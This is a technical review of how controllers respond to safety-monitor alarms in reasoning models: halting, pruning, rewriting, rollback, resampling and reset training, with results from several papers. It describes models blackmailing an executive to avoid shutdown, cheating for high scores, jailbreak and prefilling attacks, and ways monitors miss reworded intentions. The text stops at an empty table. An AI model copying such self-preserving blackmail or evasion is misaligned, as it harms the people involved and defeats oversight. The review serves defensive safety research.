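When a monitor raises an alarm, the controller can halt the whole answer, delete the flagged step, or replace it with a rewritten one. If the system is exploring several continuations at once, it can also drop the branch that contains the step. Deleting a step and dropping a branch are both forms of pruning. The choice determines what text the model continues from. In the train example, with the alarm at step 3, the options are:

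| Intervention | What the model reads next | What the traveller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the answer | Nothing, because generation ends | No answer |
| Delete the step | The request and steps 1 and 2 | An answer, unless the model proposes a purchase again |
| Drop the branch | The request, steps 1 and 2, and another step 3 that scored better | An answer from the surviving branch |
| Rewrite the step | The request, steps 1 and 2, and a replacement such as "The traveller asked only about arrival times" | An answer, if the model follows the new step |

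A safety reminder of the kind that SafeThink and SafeCompass insert is different, because it leaves the flagged step in the model's input.

### Halting the answer

A streaming guard, such as the one in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), can stop a harmful reply midway, but it cannot take back text the user has already received.

A halt can also affect later turns if the refused exchange stays in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier stops a reply from Claude, the service returns the stop reason "refusal" and the category of policy involved. The developer's software must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the history, or the refusals will continue. Retrying the same request on the same model usually produces another refusal, so Anthropic recommends trying a different Claude model. The service delivers a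 refusal as a successful response, so an operator who tracks only error rates would not notice a rise in false alarms.

### Deleting a step

Deletion makes sense if a bad step influences the reasoning for as long as it stays in the text. Feng, Kempe and colleagues found evidence of this in mathematics and science (*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, 2025). They used a language model to mark the steps in each chain that came from abandoned attempts. Among chains for the same question, those with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to reach the right answer, and this held for all ten models. When the researchers removed failed branches from chains that had gone wrong, accuracy rose substantially. The models had already given up on those branches, so writing that an idea is wrong doesn't fully cancel its influence. This is a reason to delete a bad step rather than add a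 reminder after it.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models are much less sensitive to bad steps. They altered correct chains from nine open-weight models at five different points and sampled eight continuations each time. The models usually still reached the right answer, even after the researchers inserted a false fact or a faulty step. But they used only problems that every model could already solve, and most of their alterations affected a single step. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* found its benefit in chains that had failed. One bad step in an easy task may do little damage, while a long detour in a hard task does more. Neither study involved harmful reasoning.

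A deleted idea can also come back. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model facing shutdown finds compromising emails about the executive responsible. They took chains from four reasoning models that ended in blackmail, replaced individual sentences and let the models continue. They counted how many interventions it took before a sentence's content stayed out of the chain. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Statements of a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome more. A controller that deletes only the most alarming sentence may therefore leave the plan intact. After any deletion, the monitor should check whether later steps bring back the same idea.

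Deleting a step from the middle of a chain can also leave later steps referring to text that no longer exists. *WebClipper* (2026), which prunes recorded runs of web-browsing agents for use as training data, rewrites the thoughts that no longer fit what comes before them. A live controller can avoid the problem by deleting the flagged step and everything after it.

### How models respond to rewritten text

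Rewriting lets the task continue, but the model may not follow text it would not have written. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by raising doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or contexts had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail. The models often ignored or soon reversed them. The researchers then sampled sentences from the model itself at the same point and kept those with the desired meaning. These had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail altogether.

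The ability to recover from an inserted mistake may also help a model disregard an inserted safe step. A controller will probably do better if it has the monitored model write several replacement steps and picks a suitable one.

The monitor should also rewrite as little as possible. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the whole chain of reasoning up to a chosen point without changing its meaning. This reduced accuracy more consistently than any of their other alterations, including inserting errors. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in unaltered chains, 6.8% of the paraphrased sentences and 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote chains that were 22% to 62% shorter.

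Adding a single correct step from another model did little harm, and it changed the length of the chain by less than 14% for eight of the nine models. Rewriting only the flagged step is therefore less risky than tidying up the whole chain.

### SFCoT: rewriting uncertain steps

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, combine halting with rewriting. Their system gives each step three scores from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe):

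- The lexical score comes from a list of sensitive words and text patterns.
- The semantic score comes from a small neural network that looks for implied risks, such as evasive phrasing.
- The policy score judges the step in the context of the whole chain, and looks for attempts to get around the rules.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

S = 0.3 × lexical + 0.5 × semantic + 0.2 × policy.

For example, a step with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 gets 0.27 + 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.60.

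If the overall score is high, the model continues. If it is below a lower threshold, the system halts the reasoning. Steps that score in between, which the researchers call the grey zone, go through a paraphrase check. The paper does not give values for the thresholds.

The paraphrase check assumes that a safe statement should remain safe however it is worded. The system writes several paraphrases of the step, scores each one and calculates the variance of the scores. If four paraphrases of the step above score 0.62, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.59, their average is 0.60 and their variance is 0.00025, so the step passes. If they score 0.85, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.50, the average is still 0.60, but the variance is about 0.036. If that exceeds the limit, the system rewrites the step. After several failed attempts, it issues a warning or another fallback response. Otherwise, the model writes its answer from the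 request and the corrected chain.

Because the check measures consistency, a step that is equally risky in every wording will pass. The weights are also poorly suited to detecting unassigned work. "Look for a saved payment card" contains no harmful words or ideas, so its lexical and semantic scores might both be 1. Even with a policy score of 0, it would get 0.80 overall. If that put it in the grey zone, the paraphrases would probably all score about the same, and the step would pass.

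#### Attack success and output quality

Pan and colleagues tested the system on Qwen3-8B with 195 jailbreak prompts. The counts in the last column follow from the percentages they report:

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.97 | 115 |
| Filter on the final output | 45.13 | 88 |
| SFCoT without the paraphrase check | 18.46 | 36 |
| SFCoT with halting in place of rewriting | 13.85 | 27 |
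| Full SFCoT | 12.31 | 24 |

The sample is large enough to show that SFCoT beat the output filter, with 95% confidence intervals of about 8% to 18% for SFCoT and 38% to 52% for the filter. However, the paper does not name the filter, which stopped only 27 of the 115 successful attacks. Some of SFCoT's advantage may come from better classifiers rather than from checking the reasoning.

The researchers describe the 195 prompts as a sample for rapid validation and debugging, drawn from a collection of 20,000. If they also used these prompts to adjust the thresholds, attacks would probably succeed more often on new prompts than on these.

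The paraphrase check prevented 12 attacks, a reduction of one third (the paper's figure of 49.9% appears to come from dividing by the wrong number). Rewriting prevented only three more attacks than halting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its main benefit was better output. A language model rated the replies for usefulness and naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.6 with rewriting and 2.1 with halting. A reply that stops midway is bound to get a low rating, but the gap does reflect a real drawback of halting.

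#### The loss on ordinary tasks

SFCoT also reduced accuracy on three standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Without SFCoT (%) | With SFCoT (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 76.89 | 69.84 | 7.05 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 89.84 | 82.67 | 7.17 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 69.80 | 63.28 | 6.52 |

Pan and colleagues report that the model kept an average of 91.2% of its original performance and conclude that it did not decline significantly. That conclusion is too generous, because the share of wrong answers on GSM8K rose from 10.16% to 17.33%, an increase of about 70%. They suggest that some benchmark questions contain safety risks that the system filtered or rewrote. School arithmetic is unlikely to contain such risks, so false alarms are a more likely explanation. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much of the loss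 came from halting and how much from rewriting.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, 0.5% of them jailbreak attempts, and the test results hold in deployment. SFCoT would prevent about 233 successful attacks a day, but ordinary requests would get about 7,000 fewer correct answers. That tradeoff might be worthwhile if each attack could do grave harm, but few general-purpose services would accept it.

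### Dropping branches during a search

A system that explores several continuations doesn't have to repair a bad one, because it can continue from another. Beam search is a common way to do this. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam, and repeats the following cycle:

1. Extend each text in several ways. The extended texts are its children.
2. Score all the children.
3. Keep the best ones as the new beam and drop the rest.

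Dropping a branch removes a bad step only if the step came after the branches split. Otherwise, the remaining branches also contain it, and sampling more continuations may not help.

Scoring takes a lot of compute because a process reward model has to run separately on each child. With four texts in the beam and ten children for each, every cycle takes 40 calls. If each cycle adds one token, a passage of 32 tokens takes 1,280 calls.

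*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computation this takes, with Llama 3 8B as the generator and a much smaller guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B, as the scorer. Going from two children per text to four lowered attack success from 78.1% to 56.2% but raised the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. The percentages match 25 and 18 successes in 32 prompts, so the safety gain is uncertain. At about 90 trillion operations, attack success was around 70% with beam search and around 50% with best-of-N sampling, which writes several complete replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

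#### Saffron-1: scoring all the children in one call

Saffron-1 replaces the process reward model with a "multifurcation" reward model. An ordinary reward model R reads a text s followed by a candidate token a and returns one number, R(sa). The new model M reads only s and returns a vector with an entry for every token in the vocabulary:

M(s)ₐ ≈ R(sa).

A single call therefore scores every possible next token. Suppose the beam holds two texts, each with three likely next tokens, and higher rewards mean safer text. The rewards are 2.1, −0.4 and 1.5 for the first text's tokens and 0.3, −3.0 and 1.9 for the second's. The search keeps the tokens with the two highest rewards, 2.1 and 1.9, and drops the other four. Scoring all six takes two calls, one for each text, instead of six. In the larger example above, it would take 128 calls instead of 1,280.

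To train the model, the researchers had Llama Guard score conversations after each token, which gave about 4 million rewards. The new model learned to predict each reward from the text before the token. Its predictions are unreliable for tokens that never occur in the training data, so the search excludes those tokens. The search also considers only tokens to which the generator gives a high probability, to keep the text coherent. Most of the predicted rewards were within 1 point of Llama Guard's, on a scale from −10 to 10, so Saffron-1 will tend to miss whatever Llama Guard misses.

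The main test used a prefilling attack, which forces the reply to begin with ten tokens of a harmful answer. All the defences had the same computing budget:

| Defence | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals (%) | Attack success, HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 89.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5 | 79.4 |
| Beam search with an ordinary reward model | 41.5 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-N sampling | 28.5 | 58.2 |
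| Saffron-1 | 17.5 | 40.9 |

Saffron-1 needed about 60 trillion operations to bring attack success down to about 40%, compared with 190 trillion for the best alternative. This is good evidence that the vector of rewards reduces the computation needed for search. The protection is still limited, because 33.6% of the HEx-PHI attacks succeeded even with 64 texts in the beam.

The replies were at most 32 tokens long, so the test does not show whether they would have stayed safe if they had continued. Qiu and colleagues also report no results on ordinary tasks and checked output quality only with example replies to harmful prompts, so it is unknown whether the method worsens replies to honest users.

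Applying the method to reasoning steps would require a different design. The reward model can return a reward for each token in the vocabulary because the vocabulary is a fixed list, but possible paragraphs can't be listed this way. A monitor could still use Saffron-1 to choose tokens within a step, though it would need a new reward model for each tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens.

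### SecCodePRM: scoring unfinished programs

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, apply branch scoring to computer programs, where the harm is a security vulnerability. A step is a block of code that ends at a blank line. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters mainly on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, and labelled the blocks that differed as vulnerable. For each new block, the model reads the code so far and returns

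r = P(secure) − P(vulnerable),

which ranges from −1 to 1.

One vulnerable block can make a whole program unsafe, so the overall score gives more weight to low-scoring blocks. A block with score rᵢ has a weight proportional to exp(−rᵢ/τ), and a smaller τ gives the worst blocks more weight. For block scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6, the plain average is 0.37, which looks acceptable. With τ = 0.5, the weighted score is −0.46.

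During generation, the proposed system writes several candidates for the next block, ranks them, and abandons branches with poor scores. This could save computation, but a vulnerability is rarely visible at the start. The researchers estimate that human experts recognise one after reading 40% to 60% of the code, so the system may have to write half of a vulnerable program before it has good reason to drop it.

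The published generation tests are simpler than the proposed search, because they rank finished programs. On the CWEval benchmark, a generator wrote 20 programs for each task. These are the results for the top-ranked program:

| Generator | Ranked by | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Generator's own probabilities | 56.8 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | General process reward model | 57.1 | 38.7 |
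| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SecCodePRM | 59.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Generator's own probabilities | 67.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | General process reward model | 73.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SecCodePRM | 78.2 | 54.6 |

The code SecCodePRM chose was more often secure and also worked more often. On LiveCodeBench, a test of ordinary programming, it scored one to two points higher than ranking by probability. Selection avoids the kind of loss that SFCoT caused, at least here, because it leaves the generator's code unchanged and always returns a program. However, these results don't show how well the system would work if it dropped branches halfway.

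Tests on unfinished code suggest that SecCodePRM would make many mistakes. On the SVEN benchmark, it found 56.0% of the vulnerable blocks, and only 45.5% of the blocks it flagged were vulnerable, though it did much better than the general language models in the comparison. Since about 6% of the blocks in SVEN are vulnerable, these figures imply that it flags about 4% of secure blocks. If the errors were independent, a secure program of 14 blocks would have a 44% chance of at least one false alarm.

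A search that drops every flagged branch would therefore discard a lot of good code. Ranking the candidates against one another handles scoring errors better, because if a secure block wrongly gets a low score, the search can continue from another secure one. But unlike a fixed threshold, ranking keeps the best candidate even if all of them are vulnerable, so the controller also needs a minimum score, below which it halts.

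## Rolling back and generating again

When every candidate for the next step is bad, the controller doesn't have to halt. It can return to an earlier point in the reasoning and let the model write a new continuation from there. The procedure has six parts:

1. Choose the return point.
2. Decide whether the model will still see the rejected text, a short lesson drawn from it, or neither.
3. Leave the rest of the context as it was, or add something such as a reminder.
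4. Have the model write a new continuation.
5. Check the continuation with the monitor.
6. If it fails, try again, up to a set number of attempts.

In the train example, where the alarm is raised at step 4, the controller could return to step 2, hide steps 3 and 4 from the model, add a note that the traveller asked only about arrival times, and allow three attempts. Some models learn to recover without a controller, as in *Self-ReSET* (2026). If the agent has already bought the seat, deleting text will not reverse the purchase.

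The controller also needs a rule for what to do when it runs out of attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), a recovery method for agents with a limited number of rollbacks. Once the agent has used them all, the published algorithm lets it continue, even if the reviewing model has just rejected what it is doing. This is reasonable for RIR, which aims to finish more tasks, but a safety controller should halt at that point.

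### Why plain resampling can fail

The simplest approach is to change nothing and sample again. If each new continuation is safe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k samples contain at least one safe continuation is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.01 and k = 20, this is only 18%. Other values give:

| Chance that one sample is safe | At least one safe in 5 (%) | At least one safe in 20 (%) | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
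|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.9 | nearly 100 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2,995 |

Resampling works well if the bad step was an unlikely sample, but poorly if the text before the return point makes a bad step likely, as a jailbreak prompt does, because every new attempt continues from that same text.

More attempts also give the monitor more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it passes every safe continuation and wrongly passes 5% of unsafe ones. If the controller keeps sampling until something passes, the share of accepted continuations that are safe is

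p / [p + 0.05(1 − p)].

If p is the probability that a continuation is safe, the share of passing text that is safe is 95% for p = 0.5 but only 17% for p = 0.01. When safe continuations are rare, most of the text that passes is unsafe text that the monitor missed. At p = 0.01, a controller that halts after three failures lets unsafe text through about 14% of the time, and one that allows twenty attempts does so about 59% of the time. Raising the limit on attempts can therefore make the system less safe. Raising p, usually by changing the context, avoids this problem.

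### SafeThink: a short phrase after a rejected step

In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested SafeThink on six open models that reason about images as well as text. Reasoning training seems to have made such models easier to jailbreak. On Hades, a benchmark that puts harmful instructions into images, attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% against R1-Onevision, a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained to reason.

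SafeThink works as follows:

1. The model writes a reasoning step.
2. A guard model, Llama Guard 3, scores the reasoning so far on a scale from −1 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).
3. If the score is at least 0, the step stays.
4. If the score is below 0, the controller rejects the step, adds the phrase "Wait, think safely" and samples three candidates for a new step.

According to this description, the flagged step does not stay in the context, so SafeThink is a one-step rollback with an added reminder.

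#### Choosing the phrase

A good phrase has to make a safe next step likely without changing the model's reasoning more than necessary. In formal terms, the researchers look for the phrase s that minimises

D_KL( π(· | x′, s) ‖ π(· | x′) )

while keeping the probability of a safe next step at or above a target ρ. Here x′ is the prompt and the accepted reasoning, π is the model's distribution over next steps, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the phrase moves that distribution. Suppose the target is 0.8. A phrase with a 0.90 chance of a safe step and a divergence of 0.4 would beat one with a 0.95 chance and a divergence of 1.2. A phrase with a 0.30 chance would fail the target, however small its divergence.

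GPT-4 suggested candidate phrases after reading unsafe reasoning from a validation set of 500 samples. The next steps stayed below the threshold after "Wait, think again" but rose above it after phrases containing "safely". "Wait, think safely" had the highest safety score and low divergence, so the researchers used it in all the main tests. The validation samples came from the same four benchmarks as those tests, so the phrase may work less well against other kinds of attack.

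#### Best-of-20 sampling

For three of the models on Hades, the researchers also sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step without the phrase and kept the one with the highest safety score. Even the best of 20 scored below the threshold, whereas the best of two scored above it when the phrase was included.

If 20 samples usually contain no safe step, the probability p that a single sample is safe is below about 3.4%. If two samples usually contain at least one safe step, p is at least 29%. These bounds are rough because the published scores appear to be averages over many prompts. Still, they support the researchers' explanation that the models could reason safely but almost never did so after a jailbreak prompt.

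#### Attack success, accuracy and delay

The table compares SafeThink with three other defences. The times are averages over five of the models:

| Defence | Attack success (%) | MathVista accuracy (%) | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01 | 63.51 | 7.6 |
| ZeroThink (no reasoning) | 31.09 | 54.41 | 4.6 |
| LessThink (very short reasoning) | 31.78 | 52.98 | 5.2 |
| ZS-SafePath (reasoning always opens with a safety sentence) | 31.75 | 60.86 | 7.3 |
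| SafeThink | 5.30 | 63.46 | 7.9 |

For R1-Onevision on Hades, the attack success rate fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. The researchers sampled three replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the reasoning or answer of even one. Results were similar with a different guard model as the monitor.

The comparison with ZS-SafePath suggests that a reminder works better in response to a bad step than at the start. But it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because SafeThink also rejects the bad step and samples several replacements.

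MathVista consists of mathematical questions about images, so the nearly unchanged accuracy shows that SafeThink rarely disrupts that kind of work. Ghosal and colleagues report no results for harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, where false alarms are more likely. Raising the threshold from 0 to a stricter 0.3 lowered MathVista accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4% for R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% for LlamaV-o1, with little gain in safety. GPT-4 judged only about 90% of the replies that scored above 0 to be safe, so passing that threshold does not guarantee a safe reply.

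SafeThink added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds per reply, depending on the model. The researchers timed it on jailbreak prompts, where a successful defence often ends in a short refusal. These short replies may hide some of the delay the monitor adds, which could be greater on long, ordinary tasks.

#### Steering only the first steps

In another experiment, the researchers allowed SafeThink to intervene only in the first m steps. In all three combinations of model and benchmark they tested, attack success fell steeply as m increased and levelled off by m = 3, often by m = 2. Once the first few steps were safe, the rest of the reasoning usually stayed safe without further intervention.

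These attacks were all jailbreak prompts, which contain the harmful aim from the start, so the model tends to form its plan early. The result therefore doesn't justify switching off a monitor after three steps. An agent that compares trains for 30 steps and then looks for a payment card would start to drift long after the steering had ended.

### CARE: rollback with self-criticism

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a guard model with a rollback that the user doesn't see. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens of a reply in a buffer. After every 20 tokens, the guard reads the request and the whole reply so far. If the guard flags the reply as unsafe, the system deletes the buffer and restores the model's cache (the stored calculations for earlier tokens) to its state 40 tokens earlier. The model can then continue without reprocessing the accepted text.

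The model reads its rejected reply and writes a brief criticism of it, starting with "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism goes into the empty buffer, and the model continues the reply from there without seeing the rejected text. The controller allows up to five attempts.

Hu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a dataset for measuring the safety and quality of replies. They also tried plain resampling and each half of the criticism method separately:

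| After the rollback | Harmful replies (%) | Quality | Average wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample again, context unchanged | 10.06 | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Add only the apology phrase | 6.09 | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Ask for criticism, no set phrase | 5.79 | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Ask for criticism that starts with the phrase | 4.53 | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the reply to its own. In a pilot test without any intervention, 12.28% of replies were harmful. If the two tests are comparable, plain resampling removed less than a fifth of the harmful replies, and self-criticism removed nearly two thirds.

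The waiting times also show how often the first new attempt failed, because a user waits for 40 tokens at the start and another 40 after each regeneration. Plain resampling therefore averaged 0.65 regenerations per reply, and self-criticism averaged 0.43. Raising the sampling temperature slightly, which makes the output more varied, reduced both harmful replies and waiting, but raising it too far made the results worse.

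Self-criticism lowered quality by 2.4 points compared with plain resampling. Intervening in every reply can reduce it far more. Contrastive decoding lowers the probability of tokens favoured by a deliberately unsafe model. Applied at full strength to every token, it left 6.55% of replies harmful and reduced the quality score to almost zero. When the controller used it only after a rollback, 4.57% of replies were harmful and the quality score was 49.63.

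A version that uses less compute rolls back once, applies the intervention to the rest of the reply and stops checking. With contrastive decoding at full strength, it produced fewer harmful replies than the full system (3.54% against 4.57%), but quality fell to 45.41. With plain resampling, it did slightly worse than the full system on both measures. Skipping the later checks therefore makes sense only if the intervention is strong.

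These results are for a 7-billion-parameter chat model, not a reasoning model, but they show that what the controller changes after a rollback matters more than the rollback itself.

### How far to go back

Rolling back too little leaves the start of the drift in the context, while rolling back too far throws away good work. CARE always goes back by the length of its buffer. With a 40-token buffer and a check every 20 tokens, the rollback is certain to reach the start of the unsafe text only if the guard recognises that text within about 20 tokens. The Qwen team's streaming guard detected unsafe reasoning within 128 tokens only about two thirds of the time, so a 40-token rollback would often be too short for a chain of thought. If the user can't see the reasoning, the controller doesn't need a buffer and can return to any earlier step.

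Hu and colleagues found that going back further helped more than trying more often. With a 20-token buffer, the share of harmful replies levelled off at about 4.5%, even with up to 28 attempts. With a single attempt and buffers of up to 60 tokens, it fell to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. Quality declined in both cases. A longer buffer also leaves more room for the criticism, so going back further may not explain the whole difference.

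#### Looking for the largest drop

A controller can also choose the return point from the scores of earlier steps. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, do this in MOTAB, a method for producing training data in mathematics. A small student model writes a solution, and a larger teacher model scores each step by how likely it would have been to write the same n tokens:

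V = exp[(1/n) Σ log P_teacher(tokenᵢ)].

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the teacher gives to the tokens. The method compares V with a boundary,

γ = γ₀ exp(−αH),

where H measures the teacher's uncertainty about what should come next, and γ₀ and α are settings. When there are several reasonable ways to continue, H is high and the boundary is low, so the student has more freedom.

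If a step falls below its boundary, MOTAB looks for the largest drop in V between neighbouring steps and returns to just before it, provided that the step before the drop was acceptable. In one problem, the student had to find the minimum of x² − 2x on an interval from −2 to a:

| Step | Content | V | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Finds the vertex of the parabola | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Begins to check the endpoints and the vertex | 0.61 | 0.50 |
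| 4 | Asks whether 1 ≤ a, without finishing the argument | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The alarm comes at step 4, but the largest drop is between steps 2 and 3. MOTAB therefore returns to the end of step 2, and the teacher continues from there, covering both cases in full.

At all four values of γ₀ with reported rollback distances, a substantial share of rollbacks went back more than one step. This supports the idea that an alarm often comes later than its cause, but doesn't prove it, because the same rule chose the distances and defined the cause, and nobody checked the return points against human labels. Stronger evidence comes from a version where the teacher took over at the alarm without going back. Students trained on its data did worse on all three mathematics tests. On the 2024 AIME, for example, accuracy fell from 34.17% to 30.83%.

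The alarms in MOTAB were spread fairly evenly over the relative length of the solutions, whereas in SafeThink the first few steps largely determined the outcome. The even spread is another reason to keep monitoring a task that starts out innocently.

MOTAB compares the student with a stronger teacher, which a safety monitor may not have. The rule for finding the drop could work with other scores, such as those from a guard model or a probe. In the train example, the off-task score rises from 0.14 at step 2 to 0.62 at step 3 and 0.81 at step 4. Even if the alarm comes at step 4, the controller returns to step 2 because the largest increase is at step 3.

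RIR looks for the latest saved state that does not contain the cause of the failure. A language model first narrows the search to a range of steps, then compares short summaries of the saved states in that range. Choosing the latest such state keeps as much good work as possible, but the method depends on diagnosing the failure correctly.

#### When there is no single bad step

Sometimes there may be no clean point nearby to roll back to. *FoE* (2026) examines reasoning in which a model solves a problem and then keeps writing further solutions. The researchers cut solutions 10% to 80% of the way through and sampled new endings. The error rate was always below 1% for first solutions, but for later ones it stayed high wherever they made the cut. Going back to an early point in a poor attempt was therefore little better than going back to a late one, so a controller might need to discard the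 whole attempt.

Macar and colleagues showed how an influence can spread over many steps. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and picked 40 chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept only the beginning of each chain and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model still gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence.

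Deleting one suspicious sentence from such a chain would leave most of the bias in place. It would be better for the controller to return to the point where the bias entered and also remove its source. If the controller can't identify that point, it could go back further after each failed attempt and treat repeated failure as a sign that the problem is in the prompt.

### Whether the deleted idea returns

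A new continuation can pass the first check and still bring the deleted idea back later, as happened with plans in the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied. To catch this, they searched all the new text after each deletion for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the two were similar enough, they resampled from that sentence and searched again.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that when a sentence was generated again at the same position, sentences that expressed uncertainty or carried out a calculation were usually replaced by others of the same kind, while plans were more often replaced by something else. This result and the persistence of blackmail plans can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. A plan can disappear from one position and come back several sentences later, in which case a monitor that checks only the replacement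 step would count a failed rollback as a success.

Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring because it needs many samples. A live controller could use less compute by storing the meaning of the rejected step and comparing each later step with it. In the train example, it would check for any new mention of payment or booking.

If the rejected text is erased completely, the model may repeat the mistake without knowing that it has already failed. RIR removes the text but keeps a short record of the lesson and any facts that are still valid. It leaves out claims about the agent's current state, which the rollback may have made false. For the travel agent, the lesson might be that booking is outside the task. A lesson that is too broad, such as a rule against opening any booking page, could stop the agent from looking up train times.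 The complete system raised average task success by up to 6.57 percentage points, but its aim was to complete tasks, not to prevent harm.

### Random insertion and the value of a precise monitor

All the methods so far assume that it matters when the controller intervenes. A comparison of three ways to edit a chain of thought in progress casts doubt on this:

- Random insertion adds steering text at random points, on average once per tenth of the chain.
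- Targeted substitution waits for a listed phrase, such as "leverage" in a blackmail scenario, and replaces it with steering text.
- Resampling waits for a listed phrase and regenerates the text from just before it, up to ten times, until the phrase no longer appears.

The researchers tried these methods in five settings, including blackmail, cheating to get a high score, and awareness of being tested. Random insertion generally worked best, and targeted substitution was competitive only for cheating. Resampling was ineffective in all of them, even when more interventions were allowed. The results were similar when the prompt also contained steering text. In the blackmail setting, random insertion worked about equally well across a fourfold range of insertion rates.

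Resampling usually removed the listed phrase within one or two attempts, but the model then expressed the same intention in other words. This helps explain why Macar and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about blackmail. They too used text the model had written, but they selected sentences with a desired meaning, such as doubt about the plan, which is a much stricter requirement than avoiding a bad phrase. They also inserted a single handwritten sentence at a time, which the model could ignore, whereas random insertion repeats the message throughout the chain.

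The result casts serious doubt on monitors used only to time reminders. If reminders at random points work as well, the monitor adds computation and a new source of errors for no benefit. But the detectors in this comparison were word lists, a very imprecise kind of monitor. In the setting where the aim was to make a model comply with harmful requests, the researchers examined 30 failures of targeted substitution and found that the detector had missed the relevant phrase in 83% of them, for example because the model wrote "I should decline" instead of "I should refuse". Targeting did best for cheating, where the listed phrases were probably better predictors of the behaviour. Random insertion also used its full allowance of interventions in most runs, which gave it an advantage, because it did not depend on finding a match.

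Timing does seem to matter with a better detector. In the SafeCompass tests, reminders improved safety when the hidden-state score was below the threshold but made no significant difference when it was above.

The comparison also measured only whether the steering succeeded, not its effect on ordinary work. Random insertion interrupts every chain, including the vast majority that need no correction. The damage from applying contrastive decoding to every token is an extreme case, since a short reminder is much milder. But SafeThink's stricter threshold triggered more reminders and lowered accuracy by around four points on two models.

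Anyone who builds a monitor to trigger reminders should therefore test it against the same number of reminders at random points, comparing safety and accuracy on ordinary tasks. A monitor that doesn't beat this baseline isn't worth using to trigger reminders. Rollback depends much more on the monitor's accuracy, because deleting steps at random would mostly remove good reasoning. The monitor also has to choose the return point, check the new continuation and detect when further attempts are pointless.

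## Training a model to recover from its own unsafe steps

Rollback normally needs a controller outside the model, and often a second model to score the text. A developer can instead train the model to retract an unsafe step and continue safely without either. But recovery then depends on the model detecting its own drift, and no one is alerted if it fails to.

### Reset and backtrack signals

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write a special reset token when a reply turns harmful. The software shows the user only the text after the token. The model still sees the rejected text, which may help it write a safer reply.

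Training had two stages. In the first, the model received a harmful request and the start of an unsafe reply, and learned to continue with the reset token and a safe reply. In the second, it learned from pairs of texts, one better than the other. Some pairs favoured resetting after an unsafe start. Others favoured a safe reply with no reset over one that started safely, reset and became unsafe, which discourages needless resets.

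After the first training stage, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of 1,033 safety test prompts. After the second, it reset on 49.9%. At that point 1.5% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. Since the comparison model was unsafe on only about one prompt in twenty, most of the resets were probably unnecessary. On the safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word. On ordinary tasks, the model almost never reset.

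The researchers also tested the model against four attacks. The first prefills the reply with harmful text. The second, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes a harmful reply likely, and the third, AutoDAN, rewrites handmade jailbreak prompts. The fourth is an adaptive version of GCG that also tries to make the reset token unlikely.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Success without reset training (%) | Success with reset training (%) | Replies with a reset (%) |
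|---|---|---|---|
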